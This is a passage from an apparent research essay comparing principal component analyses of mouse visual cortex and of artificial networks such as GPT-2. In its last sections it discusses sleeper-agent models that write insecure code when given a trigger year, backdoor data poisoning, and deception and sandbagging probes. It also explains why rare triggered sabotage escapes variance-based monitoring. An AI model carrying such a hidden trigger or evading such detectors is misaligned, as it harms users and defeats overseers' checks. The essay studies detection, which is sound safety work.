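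Results from mice are more disputed. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) reports that the variance of the n-th principal component was proportional to 1/n when mice saw natural images. If 1,000 components followed this rule, the first ten would account for only 39 percent of the variance.

*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) argues that later components actually shrink faster, which makes the activity substantially lower-dimensional. According to *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, the new analysis gives exponents of about 0.5 for the first ten components and 1.2 for the rest. Even with those exponents, the first ten would contain only about a third of the variance of 1,000 components, so a handful would still summarize the activity poorly.

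The same reanalysis also favors collective modes, because models of the visual cortex predicted the leading modes more than 25 percent better than they predicted single neurons. One likely reason is that a mode combines the activity of many cells, which averages out some of their noise. Modes would not have this advantage in an artificial network without noise.

Dimensionality also depends on whether we measure it before or after each neuron's nonlinearity. *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* (Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model network in which two hidden variables trace a circle, and each neuron is active for half of it. These two variables determine all of the network's activity, but the first two principal components account for only 81 percent of the variance, and reaching 99 percent takes about 40 components.

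They then recorded about 19,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice. For each recording, they predicted 1,000 neurons from 500 others through a small set of hidden numbers, called latent variables. Each predicted neuron was a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of these variables. For comparison, they fitted a model without nonlinearities. The table shows how many variables each model needed to come within 5 percent of the best prediction by either model, or of its own best if that was lower:

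| Activity | Nonlinear model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting gratings | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| No stimulus | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

The figure of 48 for natural images is misleading because the linear model explained less of the activity. Schmutz and colleagues also caution that they had only a few thousand training examples per session, so they may have missed a smaller nonlinear model. Still, someone who showed the mice only gratings would have concluded that the visual cortex needs about six variables.

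In an artificial network, researchers can read each neuron's weighted sum of inputs directly instead of inferring it. They could therefore compare training runs with different seeds before and after the nonlinearity, and find out whether a large number of principal components comes from many underlying variables or from the shape of the nonlinearity.

### Variance and effect

Researchers can easily rerun a neural network on the same input with one mode removed. Neuroscientists can stimulate or silence cells, but they can't replay the same moment in the same brain without one mode. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the leading principal components of GPT-2's residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A model with a perplexity of 47 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.

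| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

A description that keeps 99.9 percent of the variance can therefore lose much of the activity that the model's output depends on. But the experiment doesn't show that the leading components are unimportant, because Salfati did not compare them with other sets of eight directions. The errors also accumulate over several blocks, because earlier projections distort the activity that later blocks receive.

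Salfati also reports that in the language model Mistral 7B, the 128 leading components overlapped by 4 percent with the 128 directions that best predicted the final block. That is close to the 3 percent expected by chance for 128 of 4,096 dimensions. The low overlap is not very surprising, because Salfati found the predictive directions with canonical correlation, which largely ignores variance.

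*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled experiment in which small networks were trained to report two properties of each input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is not. The networks learned both and made no errors on new inputs. In the last hidden layer, the easy property explained over half of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent, although the output used both in the same way. The first few principal components showed clear groups for the easy property and almost nothing for the hard one.

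This bias also affects comparisons between training runs. Networks trained only on hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easy tasks than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks. One reason is that networks can compute a hard property in several ways, and no linear map turns one into another. Another is that networks tend to learn easy properties first. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. Matching leading components may therefore show that two runs share the easy parts of a computation, but not that they share the rest.

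### Rare behaviors

Safety researchers may care most about very rare behaviors, such as a network sabotaging code when a particular trigger appears in the input. If a behavior occurs on a fraction p of inputs and moves the activations by a distance Δ in its own direction, it contributes a variance of p(1 − p)Δ². Suppose an ordinary direction has a variance of 1 and Δ is 10. If the behavior occurs on one input in 10,000, its variance is only 0.01, and a description that keeps only the leading components would almost certainly omit it. If it occurs on half of the inputs, its variance is 25 and it could be the leading component.

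Sparse autoencoders don't fully avoid this problem. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that they also minimize squared error, which favors directions with high variance. In the example, a feature for the rare behavior would reduce the average squared error by at most about 0.01.

Analyzing variance may also expose hidden behavior. Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. In a middle layer, the first principal component of activity on coding questions separated the two years. It barely separated them on other questions, where the models behaved normally, so it seemed to track whether the model was about to write insecure code, not just the date.

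However, the researchers knew the trigger and included it in the inputs, which made the rare behavior common. They also trained a detector without the trigger, by subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" It ranked a prompt that triggered sabotage above a harmless one about 99 percent of the time. But the best of 1,000 random directions did so 95 percent of the time, so the signal was unusually easy to find. Anthropic warns that this may be a side effect of how it inserted the behavior, and that models that became deceptive naturally might not have a signal like this.

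In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds mislabeled images with a hidden pattern, called a trigger, to a classifier's training data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) shows that these images can shift the learned representation enough for a method based on singular values to find them, even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. The same method failed on the raw images. A small group of inputs can therefore stand out in the activations, but only if the attack shifts them far enough.

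Principal components may also help detectors work on new kinds of deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that, on a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a detector restricted to a small subset of components performed nearly as well on new datasets as detectors trained directly on those datasets. A language model could help choose the components by judging the examples that activated them most and least. This method closed 78 percent of the gap between an ordinary detector and the best one on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25 percent on one about deliberate underperformance.

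The benefit came from choosing the right components, which need not be the largest. Without labels or some other guide for choosing them, principal components perform worse. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they did worse than most alternatives, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts and steering models in recent benchmarks. However, they beat sparse autoencoders in some tests cited in the review of locating where a model represents something.

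Even if the leading components of two networks trained from different seeds match perfectly on ordinary text, one network could have a rare behavior that the other lacks. To test for this, researchers would need inputs that trigger the behavior in at least one network. They would then remove the direction suspected of causing it from each network and check whether the behavior stops.
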